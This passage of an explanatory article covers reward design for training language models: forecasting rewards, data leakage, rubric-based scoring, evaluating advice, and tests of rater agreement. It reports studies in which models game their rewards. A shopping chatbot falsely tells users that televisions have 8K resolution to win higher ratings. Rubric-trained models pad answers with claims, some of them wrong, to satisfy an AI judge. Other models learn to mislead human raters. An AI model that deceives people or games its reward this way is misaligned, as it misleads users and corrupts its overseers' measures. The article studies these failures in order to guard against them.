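Dividing by the standard deviation makes those two gaps the same size. The 100% forecast then scores higher nine times out of ten and lower once, by the same amount, so training pushes the model towards certainty. When Turtel and colleagues used this method in 2025, 39.3% of the model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%. One gave a probability of exactly zero that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme.

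### Keeping the answer out of the training data

A model can also earn reward because it already knows the outcome. It may have read about the event in its original training, or a misdated news article may reveal the result. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues had another model look for such articles in the test set, and tested only on forecasts dated after every training question had resolved. They also showed the model each training question only once, in date order, because it memorised outcomes when questions were repeated.

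Choosing only resolved questions can leak information too. If a developer in April collects questions about whether various things will happen by the end of the year, and keeps only those that have already resolved, nearly all the answers will be "yes", because most questions whose answer is "no" can't resolve until the year ends. A model could then score well by always predicting "yes". To avoid this in their test set, Turtel and colleagues used only questions that were due to close by the time they built it.

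Asking about events that haven't happened yet prevents leaks but doesn't solve the selection problem. Han and colleagues discarded about 36% of their questions because they could not retrieve an answer on time. Discarding a question about a postponed football match does little harm. But if the question was whether a company would publish its results tomorrow, and the program finds no results, discarding it may remove a "no". The model would then overestimate how often companies publish on time. The models could also look up prediction-market odds. That is a sensible way to forecast, but a model that learns to copy the odds may not learn much about judging evidence.

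*Future-as-Label* used a separate language model to decide what had happened. Turtel and colleagues argue that because this model had no access to the forecasts, its mistakes add only noise. That is true of random mistakes, but if the deciding model tended to answer "no" when it found no news reports, the forecasting model would learn to give low probabilities to poorly reported events, whether or not they happened.

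### Correct forecasts from bad reasoning

A lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-reasoned forecast. In the earlier example, the 60% forecast is worse than the 70% forecast, but it earns a higher reward the three times in ten that the event doesn't happen.

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in 150 attempts by AI agents to answer 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with a reasoning error, such as overstated evidence, predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without one. Outcomes can also take months to arrive.

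They therefore trained an agent with rewards based on a rubric instead of outcomes. Another language model scored each stage of the research on how well the agent searched, judged evidence, drew inferences, set probabilities and kept track of what it had found. An agent that invented a fact received the lowest possible reward. The scoring model was not given the outcomes, so training didn't have to wait for them.

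The finding about errors doesn't by itself support this approach. If flawed and sound reasoning really lead to correct forecasts equally often, rewarding sound reasoning shouldn't improve forecasts. But the errors may affect accuracy too little to show up in 30 questions, or the people checking for them may have looked for the wrong things.

The trained model's results are better evidence. Its Brier score improved from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI and human forecasters, and from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions. If the forecasts before and after training typically differed by 20 percentage points, the standard errors of these improvements would be about 0.012 and 0.016. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation for the improvement on ForecastBench but a plausible one for the improvement on Polymarket.

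Chai and colleagues used outcomes to test the rubric's *predictive validity*, or how well its scores predict the outcome they are meant to track. A designer can do this even with too few outcomes for training. The test is worth repeating during training, because a model may learn to produce reasoning that the scoring model rates as careful without forecasting any better.

### Predicting which research idea will work

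For many research ideas, the outcome is already known because other people have tested them. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, mostly for language processing. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked models which method had scored higher on a particular test.

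After training on the correct answers, a model with 8 billion parameters chose the better method in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. A version that also explained its choices reached 71.35%. With reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, the model learned to exploit the reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so the researchers had to train it on worked examples first.

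These outcomes measure something narrower than what people usually ask about research. A panel may call an idea exciting or novel, but the leaderboard shows only whether it scored higher, which also depends on how well the researchers carried it out. The score is the right outcome for a team that wants a higher score, but it measures only part of what matters to a funder that wants interesting research.

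The leaderboards also leave out most of the ideas that failed, since researchers seldom publish those. An AI system that generates hundreds of ideas needs a judge that can recognise failures, but a model trained on published methods gets few examples of them. The models' original training data may also have included some of the results. To reduce that risk, Mule and colleagues added a test on papers from 2024 or later in other fields, and report that the skill carried over.

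### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

On ordinary questions about future events, the best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to measuring improving AI systems against old human forecasts. Good Judgment's business depends on human superforecasters, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness.

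A live contest avoids the problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters at Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The four best individuals this time were still human. In another Metaculus contest last summer, AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August, including first, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems.)

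If a model already forecasts as well as its raters, rewarding it for matching their opinions could make its forecasts worse. This is a reason for designers to prefer outcomes to human approval wherever outcomes are available.

Forecasts about AI itself remain an exception. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. AI has since solved one of these famous open questions in mathematics.

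### Why advice is harder to score than a forecast

A forecast usually doesn't change the event, so one outcome can score every forecast that anyone made. Advice is supposed to change what happens. For someone deciding whether to take a job,

benefit of taking the job = how life goes if they take it − how life goes if they stay

A person choosing between a new job and their current one only finds out how one of the choices turns out. If they take the new job and are miserable, the advice to take it may still have been good, because staying could have been worse.

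Other people's outcomes are less useful than they seem for judging what a choice causes. Alexander distinguishes conditional questions from causal ones. Voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may stay bad after the election. A forecaster could then correctly predict a weak economy if the Democrats win, even though electing them does no harm. Similarly, people often change jobs because their old employer is in trouble. If they end up happier than people who stayed in their jobs at other employers, the new job may not be the reason.

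Forecasters can partly correct for this by comparing people in similar situations, but they can't be sure they have included every difference that matters. Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI on causal questions with Freeciv, a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which isn't possible with a real career decision.

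Random assignment solves part of the problem. Imagine that 200 people each flip a coin to decide whether to take a new job. A year later, 60 of the 100 who moved are satisfied, compared with 55 of the 100 who stayed. If the difference isn't due to chance, moving made about five more people in every hundred satisfied. But the results would look the same whether moving helped five and harmed nobody, or helped 45 and harmed 40. A designer could use these results to reward a general policy of recommending the move, but not to tell which individuals received good advice.

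### Asking for ratings after the consequences

Most feedback on a chatbot's advice comes at the end of the conversation, when the person can only guess how the advice will turn out. The chatbot has just influenced that guess, so it can earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the person too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when a chatbot trains on such ratings. In one of their settings, a simulated shopper asked about three products and chose one or none. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper could not. The researchers scored the result separately from the shopper's satisfaction:

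- buying nothing scored 0
- buying a product that lacked what the shopper needed scored −1
- buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

If the cheapest suitable television cost $800 and the shopper paid $1,000 for another suitable one, the score was 0.8.

As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the true score fell below zero, meaning that shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, although none did.

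Liang and colleagues then had the shopper rate the chatbot only after a language model had simulated what followed the purchase, such as the shopper discovering that the television wasn't 8K. Satisfaction and the true score now rose together, and the chatbot admitted that no television had 8K resolution. Even an inaccurate simulation can help, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by overselling the product. In a study with human participants, this training also improved both their results and their satisfaction.

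The experiment worked partly because the researchers had decided in advance what each shopper wanted. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and every shopper preferred a lower price. But someone choosing a job may not know how much they care about money until they have less free time. Later ratings correct false expectations about facts, but the experiment doesn't show that they resolve questions of value.

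Using outcomes as reward can also penalize good advice when the result is unlucky. If an adviser correctly tells each client that the firm they want to join has a 90% chance of surviving, about one client in ten will still lose the job and may regret asking. Scoring the 90% forecast over many clients is fairer than relying on one client's regret.

### Learning from consequences that arrive late

Even when an outcome is a number such as profit, it can be hard to tell which decision caused it. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, had AI agents buy produce for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. If a restaurant didn't receive what it had ordered, it reduced its orders over the following weeks. If a shelf was empty, the records didn't show how much customers would have bought, so when an agent ordered too little,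 it also lost evidence of its mistake.

Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per quarter. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, while a program following expert practice made $10,795.

The agents often noticed a problem and didn't act on it. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent had written down how much it expected to sell, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. In 323 quarters, customers reacted to missed deliveries. Agents connected falling orders with their own missed deliveries in 21.4% of these quarters. They both made the connection and protected all their customers within three days in only 3.7% of these quarters.

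Because this was a simulation, Bansal and colleagues could restart it from an earlier morning and test a different decision. When they placed the orders that two of the models had recommended in their notes but mostly not placed, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales. Real advice doesn't allow this comparison, though the result is only as accurate as the simulator's representation of a business.

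They also trained a smaller model to continue from saved points in earlier runs. On a business it had not seen, the model reversed its decisions to protect customers 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the increase could be due to chance. The model still lost money on average. It had learned to keep its commitments to customers but not to order enough stock in advance, and emergency supplies were expensive.

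A designer who looked only at profit would have found it hard to tell whether the training had worked. Measuring intermediate steps showed what had changed, but the designer still needs evidence that those steps lead to the result that matters.

### Separating what happened from whether it was worth it

Advice about a job contains several claims, and a designer can treat each one differently.

| Part of the advice | What could settle it |
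|---|---|
| **The salary is $60,000** | The contract, immediately |
| **The firm will survive for three years** | Waiting three years |
| **You will usually be home by five** | A record of when the person gets home, if they take the job |
| **You would have earned more by staying** | No direct observation, once the person has left |
| **The extra money is worth the lost evenings** | The person's own priorities |

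The adviser can look up the salary and give probabilities that the firm will survive and that the person will get home by five. A proper score can then reward those probabilities. Comparisons with similar people can give a rough estimate of what the person would have earned by staying, but there will never be an outcome to check it against.

No outcome can settle whether the money is worth the evenings, because that depends on what the person cares about. The adviser needs to find this out before making a recommendation, and a designer can reward the adviser for asking.

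Later regret is useful evidence of what someone cares about, especially if they misjudged how much they would miss their evenings. But it doesn't settle the question the way a bankruptcy does, because the decision may also change the person's priorities. Someone who moves to a city for work may come to love it and feel sure the move was right, but if they had stayed in their village, they might have grown closer to their neighbours and felt just as sure about staying. A reward based on later satisfaction would count either recommendation as a success.

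## Putting the signals together and placing the task

Each test result has more than one explanation, so no single test is enough to place a task. Several results together narrow the possibilities, because fewer explanations fit all of them.

| Pattern of results | Placement it supports | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters disagree with one another, but almost as often with themselves, and form no camps** | Independent fact or shared standard, with a lot of noise | Careless raters |
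| **Panels that trained in different places reach the same answers, sometimes because a minority won the argument** | Independent fact | All the panels learned the same written scale |
| **Raters agree closely within a school or profession but not across them** | Shared standard | One school teaches a skill that the others lack |
| **Raters disagree but repeat their own answers, form no camps, and separate panels reach different answers** | Personal standard | Raters read the question differently or lack evidence |
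| **Raters form stable camps that discussion doesn't shift** | Several shared standards | One camp knows more, or its members share a source |
| **A later event or measurement keeps favouring the same raters** | Independent fact | The event measures something else, such as popularity |
| **Raters agree closely and repeat their answers, but nothing exists to check them against** | None yet | Shared taste, shared training and shared mistakes all fit |

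### The order of the tests and when to stop

It makes sense to run the cheapest tests first:

1. Reword the question, and look for existing records of the answer, such as biopsy results.
2. Have at least five raters judge 100 to 150 items, and measure their agreement.
3. Fit models with one and several answer keys to the same ratings, which costs only computing time.
4. Ask the same raters again several weeks later, which doubles the cost of the ratings.
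5. Have two panels of specialists discuss the disputed items without contact with each other.
6. Ask each side what the other must be getting wrong, and correct the errors that turn out to be real.
7. Wait for an outcome.

Many projects seem to skip even the second step. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on training models with human feedback, most of which reported no agreement statistics in their methods.

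The designer can stop when no plausible result from the remaining tests would change the reward. Suppose the odds of a fact are 9 to 1 and the next test could at most divide them by three. The odds would still be 3 to 1, so the test isn't worth paying for. (Two or three such tests together might be.)

One mistake may also do more harm than the other. If treating a factual task as a matter of taste would do four times as much harm as the opposite mistake, the designer should treat the task as factual whenever the odds that it has a fact of the matter are better than 1 to 4.

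### How much a signal should count

Each result multiplies the odds of "no fact" by how many times more likely that result is without a fact than with one, as in the retinal example. Suppose raters keep disagreeing on 80% of tasks with no fact and 50% of tasks with one. Lasting disagreement then multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A designer who sees it should move from 50% to about 62% for "no fact", or from 20% to only about 29%.

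Several results from the same raters can be weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because a single cause could explain them all. Suppose the same eight raters show low agreement, fit a single answer key poorly and deadlock in discussion. If each result independently multiplied the odds that the task has no fact of the matter by 1.6, together they would raise even odds to 4.1 to 1, or a probability of 80%. But all three results could arise because, for example, half the raters trained under a different protocol. The designer should therefore ask how likely each result was given the earlier ones. Raters who have already disagreed twice will probably deadlock in discussion whether or not there is a fact. If the chance of deadlock is 95% without a fact and 90% with one, the deadlock multiplies the odds by only 1.06.

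Research on AI judges shows how much difference this can make. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56 even though they came from different companies, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

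Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The paper counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so when all nine models differed from that majority, they may not always have been mistaken.

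### Two tasks from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hospital wants to reward a model for grading retinal photographs, and a magazine wants to reward one for ranking short stories.

The hospital splits "How severe is the disease?" into "Which lesions are visible?" and "What is the grade for these lesions?" It uses a written scale to answer the second question, so the grade depends on a shared standard. It tests the first by asking whether each photograph shows a microaneurysm. The magazine keeps "Which story is better?" because its readers reject every narrower wording.

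Both designers start at even odds. The multipliers show how much each result changes the odds that the task has a fact of the matter, given the results above it.

| Test | Photographs | Multiplier | Stories | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One round of ratings** | Graders' answers correlate at 0.45 | 1 | Readers' scores correlate at 0.20 | 1 |
| **Answer-key models** | One key fits | 1.25 | Neither one key nor two fit well | 0.8 |
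| **Repeat ratings** | Graders correlate at 0.50 with themselves, so 90% of their lasting judgement is shared | 2 | Readers correlate at 0.70 with themselves, so 29% is shared | 0.625 |
| **Separate panels** | Panels from two hospitals agree on 95% of photographs | 2 | Two panels choose the same story in 55% of pairs | 0.4 |
| **Correcting errors** | Pointing out dust and dim screens ends most remaining disputes | 2 | Readers who skipped a page reconsider, but most disputes remain | 0.5 |
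| **Outcome** | A sharper scan confirms the panels' answers for 37 of 40 eyes | 20 | None, because sales would only add more opinions | 1 |

Before the scan, the odds that the task has a fact of the matter are 10 to 1 for the photographs (91%) and 1 to 10 for the stories (9%). The multipliers are rough guesses, so each designer takes the square root of each multiplier to see what happens if the evidence is only half as strong. The probabilities become 76% and 24%, so the photograph task still probably has a fact of the matter and the story task still probably doesn't.

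The hospital could stop there, since 91% is enough to justify better checking, but it orders the scans because they provide answers to train on and would reveal a mistake that both panels shared. The magazine does stop, but it still has to find out whether the standard is shared or personal, so it asks fiction editors to rate the same stories. Ratings from editors at the same magazine correlate at 0.50, while ratings from editors at different magazines correlate at 0.20, no better than those from ordinary readers. Each magazine therefore seems to have its own standard, and readers in general seem to have personal ones.

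### Where career advice splits

Career advice can involve a shared standard as well as facts about the employer and the client's own priorities. For example, professional rules or the law determine whether an adviser must disclose a commission from the employer.

The designer can find these divisions by giving raters one missing piece of information at a time. If two raters stop disagreeing when they see the firm's accounts, they were disagreeing about a fact. If they stop when they learn how much the client values free time, they were guessing at the client's priorities. If they still disagree about whether the adviser behaved properly, the designer has to choose a code of conduct. Each part needs its own score, because in a single overall rating a pleasant manner could make up for a wrong salary.

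### What 317 million judgements can and can't show

Splitting a task works only if people can say what they are judging. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how far they can. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements that people had already made, such as accepting a paper or voting for a joke. It covers 42 tasks in mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They divide each judgement into four parts:

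preference = checkable + describable + neither + noise and personal preference

For each task, three models were trained to predict people's choices from different information. The first used only what programs could measure, such as whether a software patch passes its tests. The second also used a language model's scores on written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud. The third used the text itself as well. If the third model predicts better than the second, the text contains something that people respond to and the criteria don't cover.

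For votes on Reddit stories, the model with programs and criteria ranked the preferred story above the other 66.5% of the time, and the full model did so 79.2%. Guessing gets 50%, so the model with programs and criteria achieved (66.5 − 50) / (79.2 − 50), or 57%, of the full model's improvement over guessing.

| Judgement | Share that programs and written criteria capture |
|---|---|
| **Editors' best-of lists of stories** | All of it |
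| **Votes on Reddit jokes** | About 85% |
| **Mathematics (range across tasks)** | 74–92% |
| **Software (range across tasks)** | 72–92% |
| **Prizes for academic papers** | 64% |
| **Acceptance of academic papers** | 61% |
| **Citations of academic papers** | 58% |
| **Votes on Reddit stories** | 57% |

Peer review and fiction had the largest gaps, but even mathematics and software had some. Programs alone captured 13% to 80%, depending on the task. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement.

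These shares don't show whether a task has a fact of the matter, because the models predict what groups of people chose, not what is correct. On a mathematics question site, checks of correctness hardly predicted which answer the asker would accept, while criteria such as a brief, clear argument predicted it better. The questions still had a fact of the matter, but perhaps most of the answers were correct, so askers chose between them on other grounds.

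A program can also check features that have little to do with any fact about quality. For example, one check for stories measured paragraph structure and how the density of action rose. Conversely, a specialist may correctly identify a lesion without being able to describe how they recognised it.

The last term in the equation is another obstacle because it combines noise with personal preference and sets both aside, but a designer needs to separate them to place a task. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that separating them requires each rater's individual judgements, which they have only for peer review.

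The study is more useful after a designer has decided to follow a community's standard, because it gives evidence on whether a rubric can represent that standard. When the full model and the criteria model picked different papers as the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. A rubric would therefore be a poor substitute for the research community's judgement of which papers to cite. However, no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an expert's rubric might have covered more of what matters.

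### Choosing a reward for each placement

If the task has an independent fact, the designer should base the reward on outcomes when they arrive in time. Otherwise, the designer should give the judges more time or better information, such as the full patient record or a sharper scan. Chew and colleagues suggest spending money on clearer items and instructions in such cases, and treat a single consensus label as a reasonable target. The designer should still occasionally check the better-informed judges' agreement against outcomes.

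If the task has a shared standard, the designer has to name the community that sets it. The magazine could reward a model for matching its own editors, but should describe the result as that magazine's taste, not as good writing in general. Even when the standard is written down as a rubric, the choice of judge still matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained the same small model with one rubric and five different AI judges. Depending only on the judge, the trained model scored anywhere from 0.296 to 0.339, which could be worse or better than Qwen3-4B, an existing model of the same size that scored 0.307.

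If the task has a personal standard, the model should learn what each user wants, either by asking or from that user's earlier choices. Chew and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement in the training data and predicting how particular raters or groups would answer. Testing should compare the model's prediction for each person with that person's ratings. Personalisation should cover only the personal part of a task, since a client who hopes a firm is sound still needs to be told if it isn't.

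### Why training makes it necessary to test again

The tests place a task using a particular set of answers, and training changes the answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose the judges share a bias towards long answers. If all the answers are about the same length, the bias hardly affects which one they prefer. But a model trained to earn reward from these judges will learn to write longer answers, and the judges may then agree more strongly about which answers are best without those answers being any more correct.

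The effect is easiest to see when agreement itself is the reward. Some developers have a model answer a question several times and reward whichever answer is most common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof that this pushes the model towards certainty in its most likely answer, whether or not it is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested the method on 32 problems where the most common answer was almost always wrong at the start. After 100 training steps the model's answers agreed more often, but none of the most common answers was correct.

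Its scores on other mathematics tests still improved, so training on a misleading reward can be useful. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports a similar result. For the first 15 steps, training on majority votes improved accuracy as much as training on the correct answers. But the gap between the vote-based reward and actual accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, so agreement became a worse guide to correctness as training went on.

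In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with rewards from a separate AI judge that checked each answer against a rubric. Three stronger AI judges that played no part in training then checked the same answers. When the training judge was weak, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of a medical model's newly credited criteria near the start of training and 65% by the end. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

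Even the better judge couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. The three stronger judges preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness and 0.85 points lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so adding claims raised an answer's score even when some were wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once, and all their judges were AI models that could make the same mistakes.

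Training can also create disagreement on a task that has a fact of the matter. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a rubric raised the coverage of clinical answers by 5 points and lowered their appropriateness by 28. On about a quarter of physicians' criteria before training, and nearly half afterwards, a judge from the same model family as the training judge passed answers that an outside judge failed. The model had learned to satisfy one kind of judge, but a designer who saw only the growing disagreement might conclude that clinical advice is subjective.

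The evidence from human raters is weaker. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training raised people's approval of a model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points while barely improving correctness. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious faults in the experiment. The model had to answer questions about stories, but the original researchers had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the stories. According to the full critique on ICLR Blogposts, after Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one setting they retested. They did not repeat the human ratings, and they accept that training on approval can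 reward misleading people.

Higher ratings can also distort agreement statistics, because raters who give most answers the same rating agree more often by chance. A designer could mistake this extra agreement for growing consensus. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a model received the top rating on more than 80% of its answers after training on human feedback, while misleading language became more common.

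The designer should therefore repeat the tests on the trained model's answers, using raters and AI judges who played no part in the reward. Some items should have known answers, so that the designer can track correctness separately from agreement. These checks need to run during training as well as after it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, that judge's scores were still rising at or near the final checkpoint, long after the independent judges' scores had peaked.
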